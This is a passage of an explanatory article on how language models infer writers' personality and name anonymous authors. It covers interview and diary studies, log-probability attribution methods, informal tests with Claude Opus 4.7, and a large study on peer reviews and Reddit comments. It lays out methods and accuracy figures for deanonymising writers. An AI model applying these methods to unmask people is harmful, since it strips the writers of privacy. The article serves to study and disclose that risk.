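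In a follow-up on the diaries, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) studied 108 people who each recorded about 15 one-minute entries on the most significant event of the day. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the entries for five kinds of mental health problem, such as negative emotion, detachment and lack of restraint. The models' scores correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average for differences between people, and at 0.28 for day-to-day changes in the same person.

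These are among the best results for models without special training, and 0.42 is not far below the 0.49 that Facebook friends reached on the Big Five in 2015. But the models had an easier task in one respect than friends who fill in a questionnaire about someone's general character. The participants described their day to the camera and rated their feelings and behaviour over the same 24 hours, so the descriptions and ratings often covered the same events.

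Similar models did much worse with interviews. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews with 555 American adults about their recent lives. Of these adults, 518 had complete scores on a 10-statement personality questionnaire. GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model rated the speakers on the Big Five traits. The correlation between the models' ratings and the questionnaire scores never exceeded 0.25, and it exceeded 0.15 only for conscientiousness. The model that the researchers ran repeatedly gave nearly the same inaccurate ratings each time. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

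A second study of these interviews, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), tested the newer GPT-5 mini. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini twice on about four-fifths of the speakers and their questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, not trained for the task | GPT-4.1 mini, trained (two runs) |
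|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09 and −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42 and 0.40 |

GPT-5 mini's average correlation was 0.01. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Wright's partly because their interviewers asked set questions, while Wright's participants talked freely. Noise in the short questionnaire can't be the main reason, because the trained model reached 0.72 against the same scores.

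The trained model's results may mean that the interviews held a great deal of information about personality that GPT-5 mini failed to use, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned to recognise which group each speaker came from. The speakers were drawn from five separate studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students, and other adults. If these groups differed in their average personality scores, a model could score well just by identifying a speaker's group. The published correlations pool all five groups, so they can't rule this out.

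Another of the study's results fits this explanation. A simpler method, which predicted scores from a numerical summary of each transcript, did no better after training on 414 people (average correlation 0.27) than on 82 (0.31). Learning to recognise five groups should take far fewer examples than learning how personality shows in speech. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that they may have tuned the method poorly.

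*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which did not rely on these interviews, also found that models without task-specific training did worst and that agreement with self-reports rose with the amount of customisation. Because training on questionnaire scores improves accuracy, a general-purpose model evidently misses some of what a text reveals about how its writer would answer a questionnaire.

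### What agreement with a self-report proves

A self-report records how people see themselves, or how they want others to see them. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues therefore described their models' output as predictions of self-reported scores rather than measurements of personality. A judge who understood someone better than that person did would lose marks wherever the two disagreed, and labels made by readers have the same problem.

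Noise in the questionnaire also limits how well even a perfect judge can score. If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.79, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.89, the square root of 0.79. Correcting GPT-4's correlation of 0.31 on the Facebook posts for this noise, by dividing it by 0.89, raises it only to 0.35, so noise of this size explains little of the gap between the models and perfect accuracy. Noise matters more for the 10-statement questionnaire in the interview studies, where the estimated reliability for openness was only 0.43, which puts the limit at about 0.65.

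A more serious problem is that the text and the questionnaire can contain the same self-description. Someone who says "I'm so lazy" in an interview will probably also agree with the statement "tends to be lazy". A model can match the two without judging whether the person really is lazy, while friends who have seen the person work hard will be counted as wrong. In the 2025 interview study, the statement with the highest correlation was "tends to be lazy", at 0.27.

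When a model matches something an author wrote to one questionnaire statement, it can also estimate the author's answers to the others. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, asked models and people to estimate how strongly answers to pairs of questionnaire statements correlate. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, beat the great majority of both laypeople and academic experts. A model that has learned these correlations can use one admission of laziness to estimate a person's answers to statements about thoroughness or planning. Human judges of character use such patterns too, so the patterns are partly real information about people. But they are information about how people answer questionnaires, which gives the model an advantage whenever accuracy is judged against a questionnaire.

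The most obvious cases of shared wording come from a forum for Myers-Briggs types, where users often name their own type. PsyPost's *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds* describes research showing that this inflated the accuracy of personality classifiers.

Ratings by other people avoid some of these problems. In Peters and Matz's small sample, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.28 on average, about as well as with the self-reports. On conscientiousness, the models and the friends agreed more than either agreed with the users' self-reports. The models may have detected something that the users did not admit, or their ratings may reflect the same mistaken assumptions that the friends made about what a conscientious person posts.

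A model can also agree closely with human raters because it averages out their quirks. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, a model trained on human ratings of application essays agreed with admissions officers at 0.60 on average, while the officers agreed with each other at 0.28. The model predicted the officers' ratings well, but this doesn't show that its ratings described the applicants more accurately than the officers' did.

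People's behaviour and life outcomes are a more independent standard than their questionnaire answers. Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's judgements predicted outcomes such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' judgements did, and some outcomes better than self-reports did. This is strong evidence that the computer's judgements did more than reproduce questionnaire answers, although Likes can reveal politics directly, for example when someone likes a politician's page.

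Wright and colleagues found that models' ratings from text also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. In the follow-up, all five of the models' scores were related to problems that trainee psychologists had identified in clinical interviews. The interviewers had asked about specific symptoms, so their ratings don't simply repeat the wording of a questionnaire. But they too relied largely on what the participants said about themselves, and the study didn't compare friends' or strangers' judgments of the diaries with the same interviews.

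## Short tests in which models named a writer

A guess at someone's name is easier to check than a guess at their personality, because the writer knows the right answer. Anyone with an unpublished draft can ask a model who wrote it, and many people have. Most tried only a few texts, so their results show that models can name a writer but not how often they do.

### A base model names Gwern

OpenAI trained gpt-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4, only to predict text. Some people with access to it reported that it recognised them. When the researcher Eric Drexler used it as a writing assistant, the character it was playing kept insisting that the text was by Drexler. A programmer gave it two paragraphs of a draft blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to her collection of drafts, with her name in it.

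People who write a lot with base models, and call themselves cyborgs, named this ability "truesight". They use the word for inferring a surprising amount about whatever produced a text, such as the writer's identity, motives or situation, so it covers both attribute inference and author identification.

In a 2024 discussion of these stories on the forum LessWrong, one user described a test that anyone with access to gpt-4-base could repeat. The user gave the model one comment from the discussion, followed by the words "comment by", and looked at which token the model predicted next.

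OpenAI's software reports the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. After a comment by Gwern, the token "gw" had a log probability of −0.167, which is a probability of about 85% (e^−0.167 ≈ 0.85). The token "G" had another 7.5%. When the model continued from either token, it almost always completed Gwern's name, so it would write his name in about 92% of continuations of that text. This figure comes from one comment and isn't an accuracy rate.

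The other comment was by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. The model gave "Beth" a probability of about 6%, slightly less than "adam", "ev" and "Daniel", so its first guess was wrong. But "Beth" was about 1,100 times as probable after her comment as after Gwern's, so the model had detected evidence of the author in the text. Gwern's name had a probability of 2.4% after Barnes's comment, so the model evidently treated him as a plausible author in such discussions whoever was writing.

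The discussion was about GPT-4, so neither comment can have been in GPT-4's training data. The weaker base model davinci-002, whose training data ended on the same date, gave "gw" a probability of only 1.3% after Gwern's comment and "Beth" 0.01% after Barnes's.

Gwern repeated the test on gpt-4-base with another of his new comments, and the model named him again. Another user asked the public version of GPT-4 ten times and got Gwern's name every time, so post-training did not remove the ability. Chat models did worse on Barnes's comment. Gwern passes on a report that ChatGPT guessed famous people in AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Timnit Gebru and Sam Altman. He calls this "mode collapse", meaning that a model's answers narrow to a few common ones.

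Gwern is also an unusually easy case, as one user objected, because he had written more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. Few other people had written about language models in such detail, so the subject alone reduced the number of likely authors. A rougher but broader test suggests that GPT-3 could identify other writers too. A user recalled asking it who wrote new tweets from random accounts with more than 10,000 followers. After roughly adjusting for tweets that mentioned the author's own name or organisation, the user estimated its accuracy at about 10%.

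### Choosing among known candidates by likelihood

Researchers have turned the same principle into a systematic method in which they give the model a sample of each candidate's writing, so the candidates don't need to appear in its training data.

Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, used film reviews and blog posts. For each candidate, they showed the model one known text, then a line announcing another text by the same author, then the unknown text. They didn't ask the model for an answer. They added up the log probabilities that it gave to the tokens of the unknown text:

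log P(unknown text | sample) = Σ log P(token | sample, unknown text so far)

They then chose the candidate with the highest total. The total is the model's log loss with the sign reversed, so the method picks the candidate whose sample makes the unknown text easiest for the model to predict. If all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, this is also the most probable author by Bayes' rule.

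In an example from the paper, the total log-probability of one film review was −958.4 after one reviewer's sample and −964.5 after another's. The gap of 6.1 is less than 1% of the total, but it favours the first reviewer by about 450 to 1 (e^6.1). Small differences on each token add up to strong evidence over a whole review.

The table compares base models with the chat versions that Meta made from them. Each score comes from 100 tests with ten candidates each, so random guessing would average 10%.

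| Model | Reviews, base | Reviews, chat | Blogs, base | Blogs, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 80% | 68% | 79% | 69% |
| Llama-2 70B | 88% | 79% | 88% | 83% |
| Llama-3 8B | 82% | 69% | 84% | 68% |
| Llama-3 70B | 85% | 79% | 82% | 79% |

Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the base model scored higher in all eight comparisons. With 50 candidates, the base version of Llama-3 70B still identified 76% of the reviewers, while random guessing would identify 2%.

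Hu and colleagues also asked chat models directly which candidate had written the text. The chat version of Llama-3 70B named the right author for about 31% of the reviews and 22% of the blog posts, although using its likelihoods to pick the author had given 79% accuracy on both. GPT-4-Turbo scored 34% on the reviews and 62% on the blog posts. A chat model's answers can therefore miss information about the author that its probabilities contain. Similarly, the output of Laubrock's base models did not reflect the information in their internal states about whether a person wrote a text.

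These results are good evidence that training on prediction is enough for a model to identify authors, but some of the success may come from topic. Reviewers return to favourite genres and bloggers keep writing about their own lives, so one text by an author helps to predict both the subject and the style of the next.

Miralles-González and colleagues tried to reduce this effect in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*. They had one model rewrite every text in the plainest possible style, then measured how well a base model could predict the original wording from the plain version. The plain version already reveals the subject, so a candidate's sample, which the base model also received in both forms, should help mainly by showing how that candidate writes.

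With this method, a base model with 8 billion parameters correctly identified fan fiction authors 89% of the time from nine candidates. Its accuracy was 70% in a harder set with 5 to 20 candidates, where the known stories came from different fictional worlds than the unknown ones. On company emails with 26 or 72 candidates, its accuracy fell to 21%, compared with about 2% by chance. Larger models did better on fiction but not on emails, which the researchers attributed to errors in the email data.

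They also tried removing the plain versions in a related task, deciding whether two texts have the same author. This hardly changed accuracy, and sometimes raised it, when an author's texts shared a topic, but it lowered accuracy sharply when they didn't. Hu and colleagues used no plain versions, so topic probably contributed to their 85% result.

This kind of identification doesn't require broad knowledge of people. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a separate model from scratch on each author's work and comparing how well the models predict the unknown text. Each model is trained on only one author, so differences between authors show up only when the models are compared. Neither Hu's nor Miralles-González's team gave people the same samples, so we don't know how human readers would score.

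### Unpublished drafts and Claude Opus 4.7

Naming a writer without a list of candidates is harder, and chat models were unreliable at it until recently. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight asked ten of them who had written a post that was not yet online. Two answered correctly, and five guessed the essayist Scott Alexander. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", a spelling from an old subscription form on the blog, so the model must have recalled something from the site.

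In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, could name her from text she had never published. She describes her tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026).

| Piper's text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a column on a foreign political TV series (125 words) | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
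| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay from 15 years earlier | Piper | Piper | not reported |

The column is the least surprising case, since Piper writes about politics for a living. She had written about education but had never published film reviews. The college essay describes the writer's love of competitive debate, and Piper concedes that Claude may have used that detail to identify her.

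Piper ran the tests in a private mode, with no stored memories. To check that her account wasn't revealing her identity, she asked a friend to run them on his computer. She also sent the text through the API, which lets programs use the model directly. Claude named her both times.

When a reader tried to repeat the result, Claude first named Scott Alexander and Yglesias. The reader's saved preferences included a long list of favourite writers, and Claude was mostly choosing from it. After the reader deleted the preferences, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Account settings can therefore influence the answer, but they don't explain Piper's result. Her checks don't show whether Claude recognised her style or relied on her subjects and opinions.

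Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, reports similar results in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026). He gave Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini a paragraph about a girl who wanted to give up dairy, the opening of a post about a family gathering, and an email about the fans in a dance hall. Each model named him all three times. In 2023, he needed custom code and a collection of posts by a small group of people to do something similar on another forum.

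All three models failed to name Kaufman from any of four drafts of his 2003 college applications, which were 332 to 602 words long. He concludes that his style has changed more than Piper's. The models may instead have failed because the drafts lacked the subjects he now blogs about, whereas Piper's essay happened to mention debate. These texts can't show which explanation is right.

### Writers whom the models barely know

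Piper also tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and Claude couldn't name them. For messages that one friend had written in a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. It mistook a second friend for a third. Piper suggests that these wrong guesses were close because people pick up habits of style from their social circle.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Justis Mills draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same errors. He argues that the model attributes other people's writing to Piper because she is well known in their niche and typical of its style. Mills has blogged under his own name for over ten years, yet Claude couldn't identify him even from a published post that accidentally included his blog's title. He accepts that models may one day identify almost anyone, but says nobody knows whether that will take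 a month or a decade.

Larger tests support Mills on the importance of fame, or at least of familiarity. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right writer in all five runs for 92.7% of comments by the Reddit users most familiar to it, but for 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users.

But a writer can be familiar to a model without being famous. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor writers on the internet, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named him from two new paragraphs about jiu-jitsu, a sport he had hardly ever mentioned online. Being in the training data doesn't guarantee recognition, though. One of Mills's readers had published hundreds of pages of technical writing, but Claude couldn't name the reader from their travel writing, even when told their academic field.

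None of these tests asked people to name the writer. A regular reader of LessWrong would probably recognise many of Gwern's comments, and Piper's editors might well recognise her columns, but few people could recognise both of them and Kaufman's emails. The models' advantage here is breadth, as it is when they locate strangers from local clues. The tests don't show that a model recognises Piper better than someone who has read her for years.

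### Chosen cases, favourite names and clues in the setting

People are more likely to publish striking results. One reader of *Claude knows who you are* imagined a thousand people trying the test each week, with ten succeeding and announcing that anonymity is over while the other 990 say nothing. The reader asked for a test on at least dozens of writers.

This objection applies to estimates of how many people a model can identify, but it is weaker as an explanation of the successes themselves. All nine answers for Kaufman's three passages were correct, and random guessing among everyone who writes online would almost never produce even one correct answer.

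However, models favor some names when they guess. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi, a Finnish mathematician and AI researcher, reports giving the model a single sentence about a topic coming up in a conversation with his mother. When Claude named anyone, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander. If Alexander had submitted that sentence himself, the same answer would have looked extraordinary. To rule out a lucky default guess, a tester needs to know how often the model gives the same name for similar texts by other people. Piper's friends provided a small check of this kind, and Claude wrongly named Piper for one of them.

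Järviniemi ran his own tests many times, without stored memories or other instructions to the model. In one test, he used two short messages to friends about experiments like these, and one message mentioned a list of Finns. In 30 runs, Claude named him 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once, and another Finnish writer, Kaj Sotala, 17 times. The subject and the mention of Finns were enough to narrow the candidates to a handful of people, without any evidence from style.

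Järviniemi's longer texts are more informative. He had written them the month before, after the model's training data ended, and had not put them online. One was about building a program to play a card game called Goofspiel, and Claude justified naming him by saying he had written about the game before. Järviniemi then removed the paragraph containing that clue, and Claude still named him six times out of six.

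With another text, on the philosophy of science, he cut sentences from the end until Claude stopped recognising him. Removing one sentence about his fear of what others would think lowered the score from 6 out of 12 to 0 out of 12. He takes this as a sign that Claude uses style as well as subject matter. But he stopped cutting when recognition failed, so that sentence may have added only a little to the evidence in the rest of the text.

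A model can also receive information from outside the text. One person who tried Stevens's test in private mode asked Claude what it could see, and it reported the user's approximate location, Bengaluru in India. If a text has a distinctive subject, knowing the writer's country may leave very few candidates. Stevens got some correct answers while his internet connection appeared to come from another country, so location can't explain all of his results.

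His results also varied for no clear reason. Claude named him in at least 90% of his attempts on one day and about 15% on the next. Some readers who tried his exact text got his name, and others got different writers or a refusal. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do.

Newer models don't always do better. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused more often and never named him correctly. Other users also saw a decline, though one reported that the model had identified the writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post. Some commenters suspected Anthropic had trained the model to hide the ability, while others suspected the ability had weakened. One commenter suggested comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same posts, which would help show how much post-training suppresses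 such guesses.

### The reasons that models give

Models usually explain their guesses by pointing to clues in the text. Piper found many of these explanations absurd. One, from Claude, was that effective altruists, whose movement she often writes about, famously love the film she had reviewed. She doubts that they do. Another, from ChatGPT, was that her college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. She thinks the models detect "imperceptible tics in prose" and invent the reasons afterwards.

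Other writers noticed similar inventions. Sotala found that Claude supported correct guesses by citing his earlier work on subjects he was fairly sure he had never written about. When he asked for five candidates, the other four were always people from his own community, often with very different styles. Claude may have recognised the community first and used the subject to choose among its members. It may also have recognised Sotala at once and then listed people it associated with him. Neither the list nor Claude's explanation shows which happened.

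When a model names the right writer but gives false reasons, those reasons don't show how it identified the writer. Piper's own explanation doesn't establish this either. If Claude's stated clues are wrong, it could have used tics in her prose, her subjects, her opinions or the fact that few people write about them. Experiments that change the text, such as Järviniemi's cuts or Miralles-González's plain rewrites, are a better way to find out which clues a model uses.

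## Naming the authors of peer reviews, comments and stories

Piper, Kaufman and Järviniemi each tested models on a handful of texts, mostly their own. In December 2026, Desai and colleagues reported the same kind of test on 18,677 texts by thousands of people. They gave a model one text and asked it to name the author, list its evidence and state its confidence. The model had no list of candidates, no other writing samples and no web access, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training.

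The researchers used the API rather than a chat app to keep information about the account holder from the model. They took this precaution because, in an early run, a programming tool had given Claude the account holder's email address, and Claude quoted the address when it attributed a text to that person.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A model can name a published text's author just by recalling the page where the text appeared, so Desai and colleagues used texts that were private or very recent.

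Most of the private texts are peer reviews, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication, usually anonymously. The set contains 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 meeting of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' identities were never public. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had helped organize the conference, and he ran all the tests on these reviews himself so that his co-authors never saw them. Six volunteers, including four of the paper's authors, contributed another 398 of their own reviews.

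The recent texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They are 1,559 peer reviews from journals that publish them, 120 papers on language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The researchers removed bylines and reviewers' names and excluded comments that contained the username, but they kept references to the writer's own earlier work.

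Opus 5.5 can't have trained on anything published after its release. It is slightly less certain that Claude Fable 5.2 didn't train on the texts, because it came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting them. Its main training data ends in June 2026, but post-training can include later material. Training on the texts is unlikely to explain its success, because it did better on the private ICML reviews than on the public comments and stories.

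These precautions rule out memorization of the text, but the model's training data may still include a good deal of the reviewers' other writing, because ICML reviewers are mostly researchers who have published papers under their own names.

### How often the models were right

| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
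|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Volunteers' reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Journal reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Papers (any co-author) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

Picking an ICML reviewer at random would give the right name about once in 3,000 tries, so even the weakest model did far better than chance. Fable 5.2 was the most accurate on every kind of text. It named the reviewer correctly for 55.5% of the ICML reviews, allowing for abbreviated first names and missing middle names, or 50.2% if the name had to match exactly.

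The low scores on journal reviews are partly due to reviewers who used AI. A detection program labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of these, compared with 39% of the rest. Fable 5.2 did best on the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, naming 78% of the reviewers, many of whom are prominent in their fields.

On Reddit, Fable 5.2's accuracy depended heavily on how much the user had written. It named 2% of commenters who had posted nothing in the same forum over a recent 12-month period, 13% of those with up to 50 posts and comments, and 69% of those with more than 500. It named 79% of commenters in a forum for C++ programmers but 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may include more programming forums in their training data because these help models write code. Fable 5.2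 named 26% of the 860 users at least once, which is lower than the share of comments it identified because active users wrote more of the comments.

The same model can appear much less capable when people use it through a different interface. In response to a simple question through the API, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 157 of a sample of 500 Reddit comments. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave the right username for only 22 and refused 443 times, usually because a wrong guess could harm someone. A refusal in an informal test is therefore poor evidence that a model can't identify the writer.

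### Telling good guesses from bad ones

Fable 5.2 answered with at least 25% confidence for a quarter of the recent texts, and 87% of those answers were right. They made up roughly 80% of all its correct answers. When its confidence was below 25%, it was right only about 7% of the time.

The other models' confidence was less useful. At the same threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol about half the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 7% of the time. DeepSeek's confidence averaged 43%, but it was correct on only 5% of the texts. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek.

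Repeating the question also helps to identify good guesses. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same username all five times for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers were right. It was wrong in every run for 784 comments, but gave the same wrong name all five times for only 94 of them.

### Familiarity with the writer

Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They asked twice and averaged the ratings. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and the share rose steadily to 76% for people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 40 of the 71 stories by authors it rated at least 1.5, but only 1 of the other 135.

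These ratings seem to reflect, at least partly, how much of a person's writing models have seen. One model's ratings predict another model's success. Opus 5.5 identified 35% of the journal reviews by people Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, and 4.5% of the rest. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's own ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it could identify than the number of posts was (AUC 0.89 versus 0.78). Among accounts with similar activity, it identified 17% to 56% of the familiar ones and at most 14% of the others.

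Direct evidence about training data is weaker, because AI companies don't disclose what it contains. The researchers instead searched an open collection of training text for reviewers' names near the names of machine-learning conferences. How often a name appeared correlated at 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 identified that reviewer. The correlation was only 0.13 for the number of papers a reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations, so academic success seems to matter less than being mentioned online.

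A similar pattern appeared when the writers were AI models. In another part of the study, Fable 5.2 had to name the AI model that wrote a text. It named the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The newest models had had little time to appear in its training data under their own names. Fable 5.2 still identified the company for nearly all texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

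A model will almost inevitably score zero on unknown reviewers in this test. It might correctly infer from a review that the writer is a doctoral student in Lisbon, along with the student's specialism, career stage and first language. But if the student's name was not in its training data, it will name someone else and score nothing. Another model could get full marks just by linking a famous reviewer to a complaint that reviewer often makes. The results therefore show how many writers a model can recognise, and very little about how well it infers the traits of writers it can't.

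To recognise someone in a new text, the model must still have learned something about how that person writes, or what they write about, beyond memorised passages. The mixture formula explains why prediction training would reward this. The "kinds" of author in the formula can be individuals, and knowledge of one person saves more bits in total if that person wrote a great deal of the training text than if they left only two comments. But the study didn't include base models, so it doesn't show directly whether prediction training produced the ability.

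### More reasoning and a list of names

Many current models can put more or less effort into reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested different effort settings on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy at the lowest and highest settings.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 7.7% |
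| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Extra reasoning helped Fable 5.2 most with accounts that were slightly familiar to it, and hardly at all with very familiar ones. Only 19 accounts were in the slightly familiar group, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts.

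Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than well-known ones. On this view, the model has stored something about the user but needs several steps to retrieve the name. It could also be working from clues, for example by inferring a commenter's job and then considering the people it has learned about who do that job. The two explanations are compatible, and both require the model to have learned the username.

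Fable 5.2 also did better when the researchers gave it ICML's public list of 3,672 reviewers. Its accuracy on 2,000 of the ICML reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. The model picked the right person for about 90% of the reviews whose writer was listed.

The list rules out everyone who did not review for the conference and includes names that the model might not have produced on its own. The gain suggests that in many cases where Fable 5.2 had failed, it did have useful information about the reviewer. It also shows how much easier the task becomes with a rough idea of who the candidates are, which a person trying to unmask a reviewer would usually have.

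### Subject, citations and wording

A model could name a paper's author by knowing who works on the subject, without recognising the writing. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that the detection program had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who work on the problem. At least one of the two was a co-author for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when Opus 5.5 was given the title and abstract instead of keywords. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named a co-author for 76%.

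The title and abstract alone were enough for more than half of the papers, so knowledge of who works on what explains much of the success. The full text added eight papers, but that gain need not come from style, because the full text also gives more detail about the subject and still includes references to the authors' own work. Fable 5.2 named a co-author for 72% of the papers that cited such work and 42% of those that didn't. With the full text, the model was also asked who wrote the paper instead of who works on the problem.

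A paper's subject alone is almost no help in identifying its reviewer. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer for 2.0% of journal reviews from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28.4% from the review itself. Both figures exclude AI-written reviews. Dozens of specialists could review any given paper, so most of the evidence must be in what the reviewer wrote.

Sometimes that evidence is obvious because reviewers recommend their own papers. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and 82 of those included the reviewer's name in the citation. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 80% of the 106, but only 17% of the others. These 106 reviews were 7% of the total but produced about a quarter of its correct answers. The researchers don't report the same split for the ICML reviews, so self-citation may explain part of the 55.5%.

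In other cases the model seems to combine several weaker clues. One reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* described himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 named him correctly with 27% confidence, citing this phrase, his views on economic growth and happiness, and his mix of British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. If this explanation is accurate, the model inferred traits of the writer and used them to choose among the few specialists it could name.

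Such explanations are more factually accurate than the ones Piper received. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon check 5,414 factual claims from four models' explanations of ICML reviews against web searches, and it found support for 96%. (Fable 5.2 was not among the four.) Like the ones Piper received, though, these explanations may not show how a model identified the author, because it could have recalled a true fact about a reviewer only after it had settled on the name.

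To measure how much identifying an author depends on wording, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to keep the content but make the author's style harder to identify. The table compares Opus 5.5's accuracy on the originals with its average on the two rewrites.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 41% | 16% |
| Journal reviews | 21% | 15% |
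| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting the text cut accuracy by more than half on the volunteers' reviews but hardly changed it on the papers. Wording was evidently a major clue to who wrote the reviews, while the papers were recognisable mainly from their content. However, there were only six volunteers, and Opus 5.5 had done much better on the two most senior (66% of their ordinary reviews) than on the other four (23%). A rewrite may also leave traces of style, such as the order in which someone makes points, or lose some distinctive detail, so the drop is only a rough measure of how much depends on style. Rewriting offered little protection to well-known writers. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

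Longer texts were easier to attribute, as one would expect if small clues add up. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. But each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may have come from better-known writers. Among the volunteers' texts, it identified who wrote 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write of other people's reviews.

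### Imitating the writers a model recognises

A model that has learned how a person writes should be able to both recognise and imitate that person's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, and had it write two comments in each user's style. They then showed each imitation to Opus 5.5 without the username and asked who had written it.

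Opus 5.5 had rated 166 of the accounts as familiar and also identified them from real comments. For 74 of these (45%), it attributed at least one imitation to the intended user. It did so for only 9 of the 219 accounts that it had rated as familiar but failed to identify, and for none of the 149 that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. Recognition and imitation therefore seem to depend on the same stored knowledge. The 219 accounts also show that a model can rate a username as familiar without having learned enough about the user's writing to recognise it.

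This doesn't show that the imitations were good. The same model wrote and judged them, so it could recognise its own mistaken beliefs about a user, as with the invented writers in SynthPAI. *PersonalBench* (2026) had language models imitate 50 authors and used a separate program, built to compare authors' styles, to judge the results. The program easily told imitations of different authors apart (AUC 0.918) but was much less able to match them to the authors' real writing (AUC 0.632). So a model can give each author a distinct voice that isn't very close to the author's own. The study did not select authors whom the models already recognised, so imitations of familiar Reddit users might be more accurate.

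### Models that can search for the person

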